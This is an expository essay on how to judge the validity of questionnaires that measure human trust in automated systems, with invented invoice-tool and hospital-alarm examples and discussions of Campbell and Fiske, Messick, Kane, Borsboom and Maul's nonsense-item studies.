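To separate the attribute from the method, a researcher has to measure at least two attributes in at least two ways. Trust and liking are suitable attributes, and questionnaires exist for both. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* used a separate scale to measure liking for a robot, with statements about, for example, wishing the robot was not around.

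In a hypothetical study, 200 clerks fill in two questionnaires about the invoice tool on the same afternoon, one measuring trust and the other liking. One observer records how often each clerk acts on a flag without doing an optional check, as a sign of trust. Another observer, who has not seen those records, notes how warmly each clerk talks about the tool, as a sign of liking. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

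| | Trust, questionnaire | Liking, questionnaire | Trust, observation | Liking, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Liking, questionnaire | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Trust, observation | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Liking, observation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske would start with the correlations between two measures of the same attribute, which are 0.40 for trust and 0.40 for liking. These should be well above zero, and they are. They should also be higher than the correlations between different attributes measured in different ways, which are 0.10. Ideally, they should be higher than the correlations between different attributes measured in the same way. The questionnaires fail this test badly, since they correlate at 0.75 with each other. (Campbell and Fiske also want the attributes to relate to each other in the same pattern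 whichever method is used, but that takes at least three attributes.)

The invented numbers come from a model in which trust and liking correlate at only 0.25. In each questionnaire, the attribute being measured accounts for 20% of the variation in scores, a habit of rating everything favourably for 70%, and random error for 10%. The attributes therefore contribute 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the correlation between the questionnaires, and the shared habit contributes 0.70. Someone who had only the two questionnaires could easily conclude from the total of 0.75 that trust and liking are almost the same thing. Variation that comes from how a question is asked is called a method effect, and the one in this example is deliberately large.

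The second method reveals this. If trust and liking were almost the same, scores on the trust questionnaire would predict warm remarks about as well as they predict unchecked flags, but they correlate 0.10 with warm remarks and 0.40 with unchecked flags. The team would need a fairly large sample to confirm this, because with 30 clerks a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Real data can look just as awkward. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1956 study by Mayo, in which 166 people were rated by their peers for intelligence and effort and also took objective measures of both. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, but the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, but it correlated equally well with measured effort. A similar problem affected even one of the best traits in a much better set of data. Trainee clinical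 psychologists' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of how talkative they were.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that two measures can correlate because they share a method, a problem that applies directly to research on trust. Suppose a theory implies that trust is related to satisfaction with a system but not to how quickly people work. A researcher who measures trust and satisfaction by questionnaire and speed by stopwatch may confirm both predictions only because trust and satisfaction were measured the same way.

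### Correcting for random error

Random error makes correlations smaller. If clerks tick some boxes carelessly, their trust scores will match anything else less closely than their trust does. In 1904, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts, the British psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to correct for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

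The trust and liking questionnaires in the invented table each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.75. The corrected correlation, which estimates how closely the two scores would agree without random error, is 0.75 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.83.

The corrected estimate is further than the uncorrected one from 0.25, the correlation between trust and liking in the model behind the table. A habit of giving favourable ratings is consistent, so it counts towards reliability, and the formula treats it as part of what the questionnaires are supposed to measure. The formula gives the correct correlation for the observations, which contain random error but no shared habit: 0.20 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.25.

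Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on further cautions that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement and that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests. They can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.75 becomes 1.16. Schumacker advises reporting such a result as 1.

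Correlations corrected for measurement error are now central to how researchers judge whether two measures are distinct. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) define discriminant validity as a correlation between two measures that, after this correction, is low enough to regard them as measuring different constructs. Of the 105 papers they reviewed from three journals on organisations and management, only one used a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Most researchers looked for evidence within a single questionnaire.

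*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, shows how uncertain such evidence can be. It estimated the relation between trust in the system and the impression that the system was humanlike at 0.871, using a ratio that, like Spearman's formula, allows for imperfect agreement among items. Some researchers accept two constructs as distinct if this ratio is below 0.90, and stricter ones require it to be below 0.85. A model with separate constructs also fitted the answers better than one that treated them as perfectly correlated, and the study concluded that the constructs were distinct but closely related. That conclusion is reasonable for the scores, but the ratio would be too high if respondents tended to rate everything favourably, and neither cut-off allows for that.

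### A network for trust in a system

Theories of trust are specific enough to give a rough network. *Measuring trust*, which compares trust questionnaires, describes a chain in which experience shapes beliefs about a system, those beliefs shape trust, which is an attitude, and trust shapes intentions and then behaviour. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* separates trust from a person's general readiness to trust, and from the supporting beliefs that the system is able, honest and well-meaning. For the invoice tool, these theories suggest the following predictions.

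| Role in the network | Prediction about the trust score |
|---|---|
| Should raise trust | Clerks who are randomly given a more accurate version score higher once they have had time to notice |
| Should raise trust | Clerks who believe that the tool serves their office, and not its manufacturer, score higher |
| Should raise trust | Clerks who readily trust machines in general score somewhat higher |
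| Should result from trust | High scorers are more willing to let the tool approve a payment |
| Should result from trust | High scorers make fewer optional checks when they would have to answer for a mistake |
| Should be related, but clearly less | Liking the tool and finding it attractive |
| Should be unrelated | The effort that the task took, or the clerk's satisfaction with the canteen |

The predictions about accuracy and optional checks are the most valuable, because they don't depend only on clerks' questionnaire answers. The last prediction is the easiest to meet. Campbell and Fiske observe that researchers can't show that a measure differs from every other attribute, only from those they included. For example, they would expect social poise to be easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but would also want to see it distinguished from leadership. Trust is difficult to distinguish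 from liking, perceived usefulness and general satisfaction.

Recent scales have passed parts of this test. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports that its trust items correlated at 0.67 with an established trust scale, at 0.53 with general readiness to trust and at 0.00 with task effort. This is the expected order, but the result for effort is weak evidence because few people would confuse effort with trust. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures a related construct, whether respondents think an AI shares their values. These ratings correlated at 0.64 with trust, −0.54 with finding the AI creepy and 0.17 with a general interest in technology. The last correlation is weak, which counts against the explanation that technology enthusiasts simply rated everything about the AI highly.

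The results of *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) are harder to interpret. Trust in AI correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used it and at 0.59 with how important they said it was to them. It also correlated at 0.28 with self-esteem and at −0.31 with loneliness. Confident people with many friends may well find it easier to trust a machine. But people who tend to describe everything, including themselves, favourably would produce the same pattern.

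*Measuring the menu, not the food* argues that some correlations between questionnaires reflect the meanings of words rather than facts about people. English speakers know that a "dependable" system is one that people can trust, so their ratings of dependability and trust will go together whatever the system is like. What looks like a network of psychological laws may therefore consist partly of relations between word meanings. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2023) uses simulations and survey data to argue that a measure can fit its network and still be biased. Both problems are worst when every measure in the network is a questionnaire.

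### Do psychologists test their networks?

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify construct validity. Articles typically say that a measure "has demonstrated" construct validity, as if a measure either had it or did not, and the true validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Repeating studies doesn't solve the problem, because an invalid measure can give consistent results. If psychologists measured intelligence by hair length, for example, they would reliably find that women are more intelligent than men.

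Schimmack wants researchers to measure each construct by at least three independent methods and to fit a statistical model of how the construct produces the scores. Two methods are too few because the correlation between them doesn't show how valid each one is. In the invented table, the trust questionnaire and the observation of unchecked flags correlate at 0.40. Both could be mediocre measures of trust, or one could be excellent and the other poor.

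Suppose the team adds a game in which clerks bet small sums on whether a flag is correct, and the bets correlate at 0.30 with the questionnaire and at 0.60 with the observations. If trust is the only thing that connects the three measures, it accounts for 0.40 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 20% of the variation in questionnaire scores. The same calculation gives 80% for the observations and 45% for the bets. But if bold clerks bet more and check less, the 0.60 is partly due to boldness, and the calculation underestimates how much of the variation in questionnaire scores trust accounts for. *Trust in automated vehicles* discusses other methods the team could use, such as eye tracking, skin conductance and recordings of brain activity.

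Schimmack gives an example involving children with attention problems. Mothers' ratings of how well a child was organised correlated at 0.44 with fathers' ratings of the same thing. Mothers' ratings of how well the child listened correlated almost as strongly with fathers' ratings of organisation, at 0.43. A statistical model that also included teachers' ratings estimated the correlation between "listening" and "being organised" at 0.99, so the two checklist symptoms were effectively one in these ratings.

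One objection is that psychology isn't ready for such models. Schimmack quotes the testing theorist Michael Kane, who would favour them where theory is strong enough but thinks that in most areas "the required theory is lacking". Schimmack concedes that this may be true of educational testing, but points out that researchers in industrial psychology had estimated construct validity with rudimentary theories. They found that less than half of the variation in scores reflected the intended constructs. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* raises a different objection, that the view of theories as nomological networks is outmoded. It recommends that researchers judge a theory by how well it explains the evidence as well as by whether its predictions come true.

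Schimmack reanalysed a multitrait-multimethod data set on the Implicit Association Test, which uses the speed of people's responses to measure attitudes they might not report. The researchers who had collected the data replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* They welcomed the reanalysis but showed that other theoretically motivated modelling choices led to different conclusions. They still considered the validation of the test incomplete. A numerical estimate of construct validity therefore depends on the model used to calculate it, and competent researchers may choose different models.

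Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the most faithful statistical version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix often fails to produce usable estimates, even with simulated data designed to suit it, and that experts do not agree on a replacement. They propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's simple comparisons, but with correlations corrected for measurement error and formal tests of whether one correlation is larger than another. They also treat the second dimension of the matrix as potentially interesting in itself. In their demonstration, which used data from 18,047 school students, that dimension was school subjects.

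Cost may become less of an obstacle. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, argues that AI makes it cheap to create new measures and to check them against the other outcomes in a network. But if one AI model produced all the measures, they could share that model's errors, much as two questionnaires answered by the same person share that person's response habits.

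Kane's objection partly applies to trust. No theory implies that trust scores should correlate at exactly 0.45 with unchecked flags, so there would be reason to doubt a precise percentage for the validity of a trust questionnaire. But existing theory implies that the questionnaire should predict unchecked flags better than a liking questionnaire does, and the invoice team could test that. It could also add the liking questionnaire to its randomised comparison of versions with and without explanations. The colleague's suspicion would be more plausible if liking rose as much as trust and clerks checked as often as before, but hard to maintain if trust rose, liking stayed the same and clerks made fewer optional checks.

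## Is validity a property of tests or of interpretations?

Researchers often write that they used "a validated trust scale", which treats validity as a property of the scale. Many testing theorists consider this a mistake because, in their view, only conclusions drawn from the scores can be valid. Others think that validity does belong to the test. *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, a textbook, acknowledges that no definition satisfies everyone.

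Suppose a hospital has monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. At a staff meeting, 40 of its 300 nurses rate six statements about the alarm system, such as "The alarm system is dependable", from 1 to 7. The average is 5.6. The manager who bought the system concludes from this score that nurses trust it. She plans to do without the technician who watches the screens at night and phones a nurse when an alarm looks serious, because she expects nurses who trust the alarms to respond without a phone call.

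### Validity as a judgement about conclusions

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and to the actions people base on them. Applied to the nurses, his argument runs roughly as follows:

- A score depends on the people who answer and on the setting, as well as on the questions. Nurses may be franker on an anonymous website than at a meeting run by the manager.
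- The same questionnaire can therefore support a conclusion in one setting and not in another.
- People also draw several conclusions from one score. The manager infers that nurses trust the system, that they will respond at night and that the technician can go, and evidence for one of these may not support the others.
- What a researcher has to defend is therefore each conclusion, and not the questionnaire.

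Messick called this view unified because it treats content validity and criterion validity as evidence for construct validity. Testers had previously regarded the three as separate types that could substitute for one another.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) take the same position. The current edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and describes the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. It distinguishes five sources of evidence. Three American organisations, for psychologists, education researchers and measurement specialists, have published the Standards together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

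| Source of evidence | What a researcher could examine in the nurses' case |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the six statements cover everything the researcher means by trust |
| Response processes | What nurses are thinking about when they choose a rating |
| Internal structure | Whether the six ratings rise and fall together, as they should if they reflect one attitude |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores are higher on wards with more accurate alarms, and agree better with another trust measure than with a measure of liking |
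| Consequences | Whether nurses respond to alarms as well as before once the technician has gone |

Messick's own list has six entries because he treats whether a conclusion holds across groups, settings and tasks as a separate question. Researchers don't always need every kind of evidence on either list. A claim that scores predict who will respond to alarms needs evidence about responses, but not necessarily about whether the statements cover the whole of trust. But plenty of evidence for one part of a claim doesn't make up for missing evidence on another.

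Messick argues that a measure can go wrong in two ways. It can leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. If none of the six statements mentions false alarms, a nurse who ignores half the alarms as nonsense might still call the system dependable because it has never missed an emergency. A measure can also pick up something other than the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. The nurses know that the manager chose the system, and some may rate it highly to please her. Messick thinks both problems affect every assessment, so it is more useful to ask how serious they are than whether they exist.

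Reducing one problem can make the other worse. Adding a statement about false alarms would fill the gap, but nurses might use it to complain about the noise. Whether their annoyance contaminates the score depends on how the construct is defined. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader ability that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, annoyance contaminates a trust score only if the researcher's definition of trust excludes feelings.

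### Whether consequences count

The last row of the table is the controversial one. If the technician leaves and a nurse fails to respond to a serious alarm, the outcome is bad, but it is hard to see how that could change whether nurses trusted the system in March. Messick acknowledges the objection that including social consequences overloads the concept of validity. He replies that validity has always involved values, since even the name of a construct carries a judgement. Calling the score "trust" rather than "complacency" suggests that a high score is good.

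He also argues that harm counts against the interpretation of a score only if someone can trace it to something the measure left out or wrongly picked up. An inquiry into the missed alarm might find that nurses had long considered most night-time alarms false, which the questionnaire never asked about. The harm would then have exposed a gap in the measure. If the inquiry found instead that two nurses were looking after thirty patients, the missed alarm would be evidence of a staffing problem rather than a fault in the questionnaire.

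The Standards make the same distinction. In one of their examples, a personality test predicts job performance, but some applicants think it invades their privacy and form a low opinion of the employer. The employer might reasonably drop the test for that reason, even though its predictions are as accurate as before.

Shepard (2016) defends a broad view of validity. She argues that people always design a test for some purpose, so researchers should organise validation around particular uses and investigate unintended effects as well as intended ones. This is persuasive for the manager, who knew how she wanted to use the score before she collected it. It is less helpful to a researcher who publishes a trust questionnaire and can't foresee how hospitals will use it. The Standards accordingly require developers to support the interpretations they recommend and users to evaluate the evidence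 for their own setting.

Under Messick's limit, both sides would probably investigate the cause of the missed alarm, and neither would conclude from the harm alone that the nurses had never trusted the system. They would still disagree about whether studying the technician's departure is part of validating the score or a separate study of hospital policy.

### Validity as a chain of reasoning

Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports a more practical complaint about the unified view, which is that it doesn't tell test developers where to begin collecting evidence or when to stop. Michael Kane's approach is an attempt to fix this. He introduced it in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) and gave a much fuller account two decades later (see Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*). The researcher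 first writes out every inference between the answers and the final decision, with the assumptions behind it, and then checks whether those inferences are plausible. For the nurses, the chain looks like this:

1. Scoring takes the manager from 240 ratings to an average of 5.6. It assumes that nurses understood the statements, ticked what they meant and had their answers combined sensibly.
2. Generalisation takes her from 5.6 to the average she would have found with other suitable statements, on other days and with all 300 nurses.
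3. Extrapolation takes her from how nurses answer such statements to the attitude they have towards the alarm at work, when a patient could come to harm.
4. The decision takes her from that attitude to doing without the technician. It assumes that nurses who trust the alarm will respond to it at night, and that the alarm is good enough to deserve their trust.

Each step needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who train and assess professionals, recommends trying out the wording and answer options to support scoring, checking the sampling plan and the consistency of the items to support generalisation, and using a realistic setting to support extrapolation.

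The manager's generalisation is shaky because her sample wasn't random. With ratings as spread out as the invoice team's, a random sample of 40 would usually give an average within 0.4 of the figure for all 300 nurses. Her sample consisted of people who could attend a daytime meeting, which presumably left out most of the night nurses. She could repair the generalisation by sending them the questionnaire.

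Extrapolation is the weakest step. The nurses filled in the form in a meeting room, with no patient in danger, for the person who had bought the system. They may think quite differently of it at three in the morning, after the tenth false alarm, and the manager has collected no evidence about that. Her decision also needs more support, because nurses can trust a bad alarm. But the hospital probably has records of how often the system was wrong, which she could check.

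A rough calculation shows why it helps to find the weakest step. Suppose the manager thinks that scoring, generalisation and the decision each have a 90% chance of being sound if the steps before them are, and that extrapolation has a 50% chance. The chance that the whole chain is sound is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36%. If she improves the scoring until she is 99% sure of it, that rises to 40%. If she instead does a modest study of extrapolation and becomes 60% sure of that step, it rises to 44%. Researchers who report ever more careful statistics on a questionnaire's consistency are often working on a step that was already fairly strong.

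### Can validation ever end?

Every assumption in the chain rests on others, so validation will never end if it means checking them all. Defending each scale by comparing it with another leads to the same kind of regress.

Kane argues that the amount of evidence needed depends on how much the researcher claims. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who uses them to mark students on one course may only need to compare the questions with the aims of the course, while a broader interpretation of the same scores would need much stronger evidence. The manager could claim only that 40 nurses, on one afternoon, mostly agreed with six favourable statements about the alarm system, and would then need to defend only the scoring step. But a researcher who makes a modest claim in the methods section and then puts "trust" in the title has made the larger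 claim again.

The Standards accept that researchers could always collect more evidence, but also that they can at some point reach a defensible judgement, which stands until there is a strong reason to question it. That point should come later when more is at stake. Six statements and an afternoon's work might be enough to decide whether to hold a training session about the alarms, but not to decide that nobody needs to watch the screens at night.

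Messick had a different worry about Kane's approach, that the person who writes the argument can leave out a step. In an early illustration, Kane listed seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that none of them dealt with the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. The manager's average has the same property. A nurse who gives 7 to three statements and 3 to the other three gets the same score as a nurse who gives 5 to all six, and the chain above rests on the unstated assumption that the two trust the system equally. Messick's and Kane's approaches work quite well together. Messick suggested using his six aspects to check an argument for omissions, which seems sensible, and Shepard recommends Kane's approach for deciding which claims most need investigation.

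### Validity as a fact about the test

In *Validity and Truth*, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues van Heerden and Mellenbergh reject much of this. They begin with the ordinary idea that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They then ask what it could mean to call the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid, other than that it is true. If it means only that, the word "valid" adds nothing, and we might as well keep it for tests. An IQ test is then valid for measuring intelligence if its scores do measure intelligence. They agree that researchers collect evidence for interpretations, but argue that a test's being valid differs from our having evidence that it is, just as a statement can be true before anyone has verified it.

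So far the disagreement is partly about words. "The questionnaire is valid for measuring these nurses' trust" and "it is correct to interpret these nurses' scores as trust" are nearly the same claim. The more substantive question is what would make the claim true. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) requires that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the scores. Nobody can measure something that doesn't exist, and if the attribute exists but doesn't affect the scores, they reflect something else or nothing at all. On this account, validity doesn't depend on the consequences of using the test.

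For the manager's claim, this means that nurses must really differ in how much they trust the alarm system, whether or not anyone gives them a questionnaire, and that those differences must be part of the reason some tick 6 and others tick 4. Trust can't just be a name for the average of six ratings. Messick was less strict. As Hathcoat explains, he thought that constructs were usually imperfect attempts to describe traits that exist independently of us, but that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality.

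Trust may not be a single attribute here. A nurse can trust the system's silence, believing that her patients are fine when it is quiet, and she can trust its alarms, believing that a patient needs her when it sounds. Suppose a new questionnaire has three statements about each, and the averages are 4.0 for silence and 6.0 for alarms, or 5.0 overall. The hospital then makes the system more sensitive. It misses fewer emergencies but produces more false alarms, and the averages become 6.0 for silence and 4.0 for alarms. The overall score is still 5.0, although the nurses' attitudes have changed a great deal. If the two kinds of trust can move in opposite directions, the overall score doesn't measure a single attribute, even if nurses who are high on one are usually high on the other.

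Borsboom (2006) writes in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that researchers who took such questions seriously would first say whether the attribute comes in degrees or in types, how many dimensions it has and how it is linked to the scores, and would explain how the instrument works. He complains that psychologists typically add up the ratings and treat the total as the attribute. Adding up ratings would rank people from low to high even if their trust differed in kind rather than in amount.

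In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a statistical model of differences between people supports causal conclusions about those differences, but not about what goes on within one person. Trust might explain why one nurse scores 6 and another 4. But a nurse's score may not drop from 6 to 4 when her own trust falls, because she may remember her last answer and repeat it. To show that scores follow a person's trust over time, researchers have to study and model changes within individuals.

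### Can correlations establish the cause?

Suppose that nurses with higher scores look at the screens less often. Trust may explain both, but experience could produce the same correlation if senior nurses give more generous ratings and feel less need to check. Borsboom and colleagues consider correlation a hopeless definition of measurement, since most things correlate at least slightly and every test would then measure almost everything to some extent. They conclude in their 2004 article that validation research should examine the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's relations with other attributes.

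An experiment like the training exercise with the less accurate invoice tool gets closer. If nurses who are randomly given more false alarms rate the system lower, the false alarms lowered the ratings, but they might have done so by reducing trust or by annoying the nurses. In another experiment, all the nurses could hear the same alarms, but a random half could first read a genuine report that this model had missed an emergency at another hospital. The report would give them a reason to trust the system less without exposing them to more false alarms. If ratings fell in both experiments, annoyance would be a poor explanation, though one could still argue that the questionnaire measures beliefs about accuracy and not trust.

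Experiments can test causal claims in a way that correlations can't, but they also eliminate rival explanations one at a time. Correlations are still useful for testing a causal claim, because the claim implies that some correlations should exist. Nobody can be certain of the cause, but this is true of most causal claims in science.

A more awkward objection is that the definition is too broad. If trust affects the ratings slightly and liking affects them a lot, both conditions hold for trust and for liking, so the questionnaire is a valid measure of each. Borsboom's account can consistently treat the quality of measurement as a separate matter, but a manager told that her questionnaire is valid will assume that it measures trust better than this. One could instead require that only trust has a systematic effect on the scores, as the simplest statistical models of measurement do, but hardly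 any questionnaire would meet that standard.

### What the choice changes for a researcher

Much of the work is the same whichever account of validity a researcher prefers. To find out whether the nurses trust their alarm system, she should define trust, check how nurses read the statements, ask the night staff, and look for situations in which trust and liking would produce different ratings. Under any account, she cannot infer that nurses trust the alarm just because someone else once tested the questionnaire on pilots.

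The choice matters more if the hospital only wants to predict something. Suppose scores predict which nurses respond to an alarm within 30 seconds, and the hospital uses them to decide who gets extra training. Under the Standards or Kane's approach, good evidence of prediction does much to justify that use, even if nobody knows whether the scores reflect trust, diligence or good hearing. On Borsboom's account, the scores are a useful predictor, but whether the questionnaire measures trust is still an open question.

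The answer also affects how much a researcher has to commit to. On Borsboom's account, calling the questionnaire a valid measure of trust commits her to the claim that trust exists and produces the answers, and the example of silence and alarms suggests that she may need two scores. Messick or Kane would let her defend an overall score as a useful summary, provided she says that it is a summary and shows that it is useful. But she would then have to give the hospital evidence about the decision the summary is meant to support, which a follower of Borsboom could leave to the manager.

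## Why high reliability and a good factor fit are not enough

When researchers call a trust questionnaire validated, they often mean that its items agreed with each other, a factor analysis gave a clear result, and the score correlated with some other score. Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, calls these checks the "classic trinity". The first two use only the correlations among the items, which testing specialists call evidence of internal structure. In 2017, measurement researcher Andrew Maul obtained excellent results on both from meaningless questions.

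### Alpha rises with the number of items

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of item agreement, has a simple form when all the items have the same spread. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, it is

standardised alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even if its items are only weakly related. Suppose the invoice team writes 12 items with an average correlation of 0.30, so that a typical pair shares 9% of its variation. Alpha is 12 × 0.30 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.30) = 3.6 ÷ 4.3, or about 0.84, and researchers commonly treat 0.70 or 0.80 as good enough. With four such items alpha would be 0.63, and with 30 it would be 0.93. Alpha rises because, as items are added, their individual peculiarities tend to cancel out while whatever they have in common accumulates.

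Alpha can be high even when the items concern different things. Suppose six of the 12 items ask whether the tool is accurate and six ask whether it looks attractive, and that items correlate at 0.60 within each group and at zero between the groups. Of the 66 pairs, 30 are within a group and 36 are between groups, so the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, even though the total score combines two unrelated opinions.

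*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a questionnaire about the personality of conversational agents. In one experiment, its alphas reached 0.95 for conscientiousness and 0.96 for agreeableness, although the researchers could not establish a stable factor structure. They sensibly advise caution about those alphas.

### A factor does not come with a name

Factor analysis can detect the problem of the two groups. A factor is an unobserved variable that a statistical model assumes in order to explain why items correlate. The simplest version has one factor, and for each item it states that

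answer = loading × factor + error

The loading measures how strongly the item reflects the factor, and the error is everything that affects that item alone. If all the variables are standardized, the model implies that the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for "I can trust the system" and 0.7 for "The system is dependable", the two items should correlate at 0.56. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit them. It would fit the questionnaire on accuracy and attractiveness badly, because items with sizeable loadings on one factor can't correlate at zero.

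Researchers usually report the success of the model with three fit indices:

- SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) compares the correlations in the data with the correlations that the model implies. A value of 0.05 means, roughly, that the model typically misses a correlation by 0.05.
- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) compares the model's misfit with the misfit that chance alone would produce. The measure of misfit is a statistic called chi-square, and its expected value under a correct model is the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings in this case. RMSEA is √((chi-square − degrees of freedom) ÷ (degrees of freedom × (number of people − 1))), or zero if chi-square is smaller than expected.
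- CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model with a baseline model in which no items correlate at all. A value of 0.95 means that the factor removes 95% of the baseline's misfit beyond what chance would produce.

Common rules of thumb require a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08, though many researchers accept somewhat worse values.

These comparisons use only answers to the questionnaire, and the researcher has to name the factor. In the invented data used earlier to illustrate method effects, a habit of rating everything favourably accounted for 70% of the variation in trust scores, and trust accounted for 20%. If every item mixed the two in the same proportion, a one-factor model would fit perfectly, and the team would presumably name the factor "trust" even though it mostly reflected the rating habit.

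### Maul's nonsense questionnaires

Maul asked whether the usual checks would expose a questionnaire that was not designed to measure anything. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) summarises his three studies. For the first, Maul took the psychologist Carol Dweck's eight-item scale of beliefs about whether people can change their intelligence, and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a made-up word from the philosophy of language. One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". He told his 400 respondents that he was interested in their gut feelings, that there were no right or wrong answers, and that they should not look up unfamiliar words.

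The items in the second study were Lorem Ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Maul ran them through Google Translate to check that they had no recoverable meaning. The items in the third study had no text, only a number and the answer options.

| Items | Example | Alpha | Variation shared by the items that the factors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are" | 0.91 | 99%, with two correlated factors |
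| Lorem Ipsum | "Sale mollis qualisque eum id, molestie constituto ei ius" | 0.96 | 92%, with one factor |
| No text | "1." | 0.96 | 98%, with one factor |

The gavagai score also correlated at 0.41 with Dweck's real scale, and at 0.09 with each of the personality traits agreeableness and openness. The last two correlations are tiny but statistically significant. An author who believed gavagai was real could have reported a reliable scale with a clear structure and plausible correlations with other measures. Maul concluded that such favourable results are closer to "a default expectation for survey response data" than to evidence of validity.

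Blank items can produce a high alpha if respondents differ from one another but each gives the same answer throughout. If half of them tick 2 for every item and the other half tick 4, every pair of items correlates perfectly and alpha is 1. Mari (2017) explains in *Can formal methods provide (necessary and) sufficient conditions for measurement?* that respondents repeated their answers as long as the questions looked alike, and that this repetition was then analysed as if it had a meaning. Mari, who works mainly on physical measurement, adds that an object on a weighing scale doesn't have to understand the procedure, whereas a questionnaire works only if the respondent understands the questions.

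Mari also thinks Maul's instructions encouraged the result, and wonders what would have happened if Maul had asked people to think twice and let them answer "don't know". This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but ordinary questionnaires often lack a "don't know" option too.

Another possible explanation is that the respondents were not reading. Maul recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kay (2025) gave people on several such sites 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs correlated positively, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Attention checks did not solve the problem. On two other sites, Connect and Prolific, most of the pairs correlated negatively, as they should. But Kay's data may not describe the workers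 of 2017, and Arias and colleagues later obtained results much like Maul's on Prolific, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

### What people were doing when they answered

In *How to Measure Nothing*, Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) disputed the premise that the gavagai questionnaire measured nothing. A respondent who takes "gavagai" to mean stubbornness can answer all eight items consistently by considering how much people can change their stubbornness. Another may do the same with courage. The factor would then reflect how changeable respondents consider whatever they had in mind. Rhemtulla and colleagues call this "an untraceable amalgam of idiosyncratic interpretations". It would be a peculiar variable, but it would really differ between people and affect their answers.

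They also pointed out that the items were practically interchangeable, and those in the third study were identical except for their numbers. Alpha and factor analysis depend entirely on the correlations among items, and repeated versions of a question will correlate however people interpret it. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the result a "bloated specific", a narrow topic that looks like a major dimension because the researcher asked about it so many times. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have found it more damning if items picked at random from different existing scales had produced equally good statistics. They doubted this would happen, because researchers typically have to test, reword and drop items before a scale gives such results.

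Arias and colleagues then repeated the gavagai study with 610 people and asked them afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning; 81.3% said they had. The table shows the gavagai scale's results for each group.

| What "gavagai" meant to them | Share of people | Alpha | Correlation with the real scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
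| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Everyone together | 100% | 0.92 | 0.54 |

These results support Rhemtulla and colleagues. The nonsense scale was nearly the same questionnaire as the real one for people who read "gavagai" as "intelligence", and alpha was poor among people who gave the word no meaning. The whole sample appeared to have two factors, one for items stating that people can change their gavagai and one for items stating that they can't. But the groups that gave the word a meaning showed only one factor, so the second apparently came from people who gave it none.

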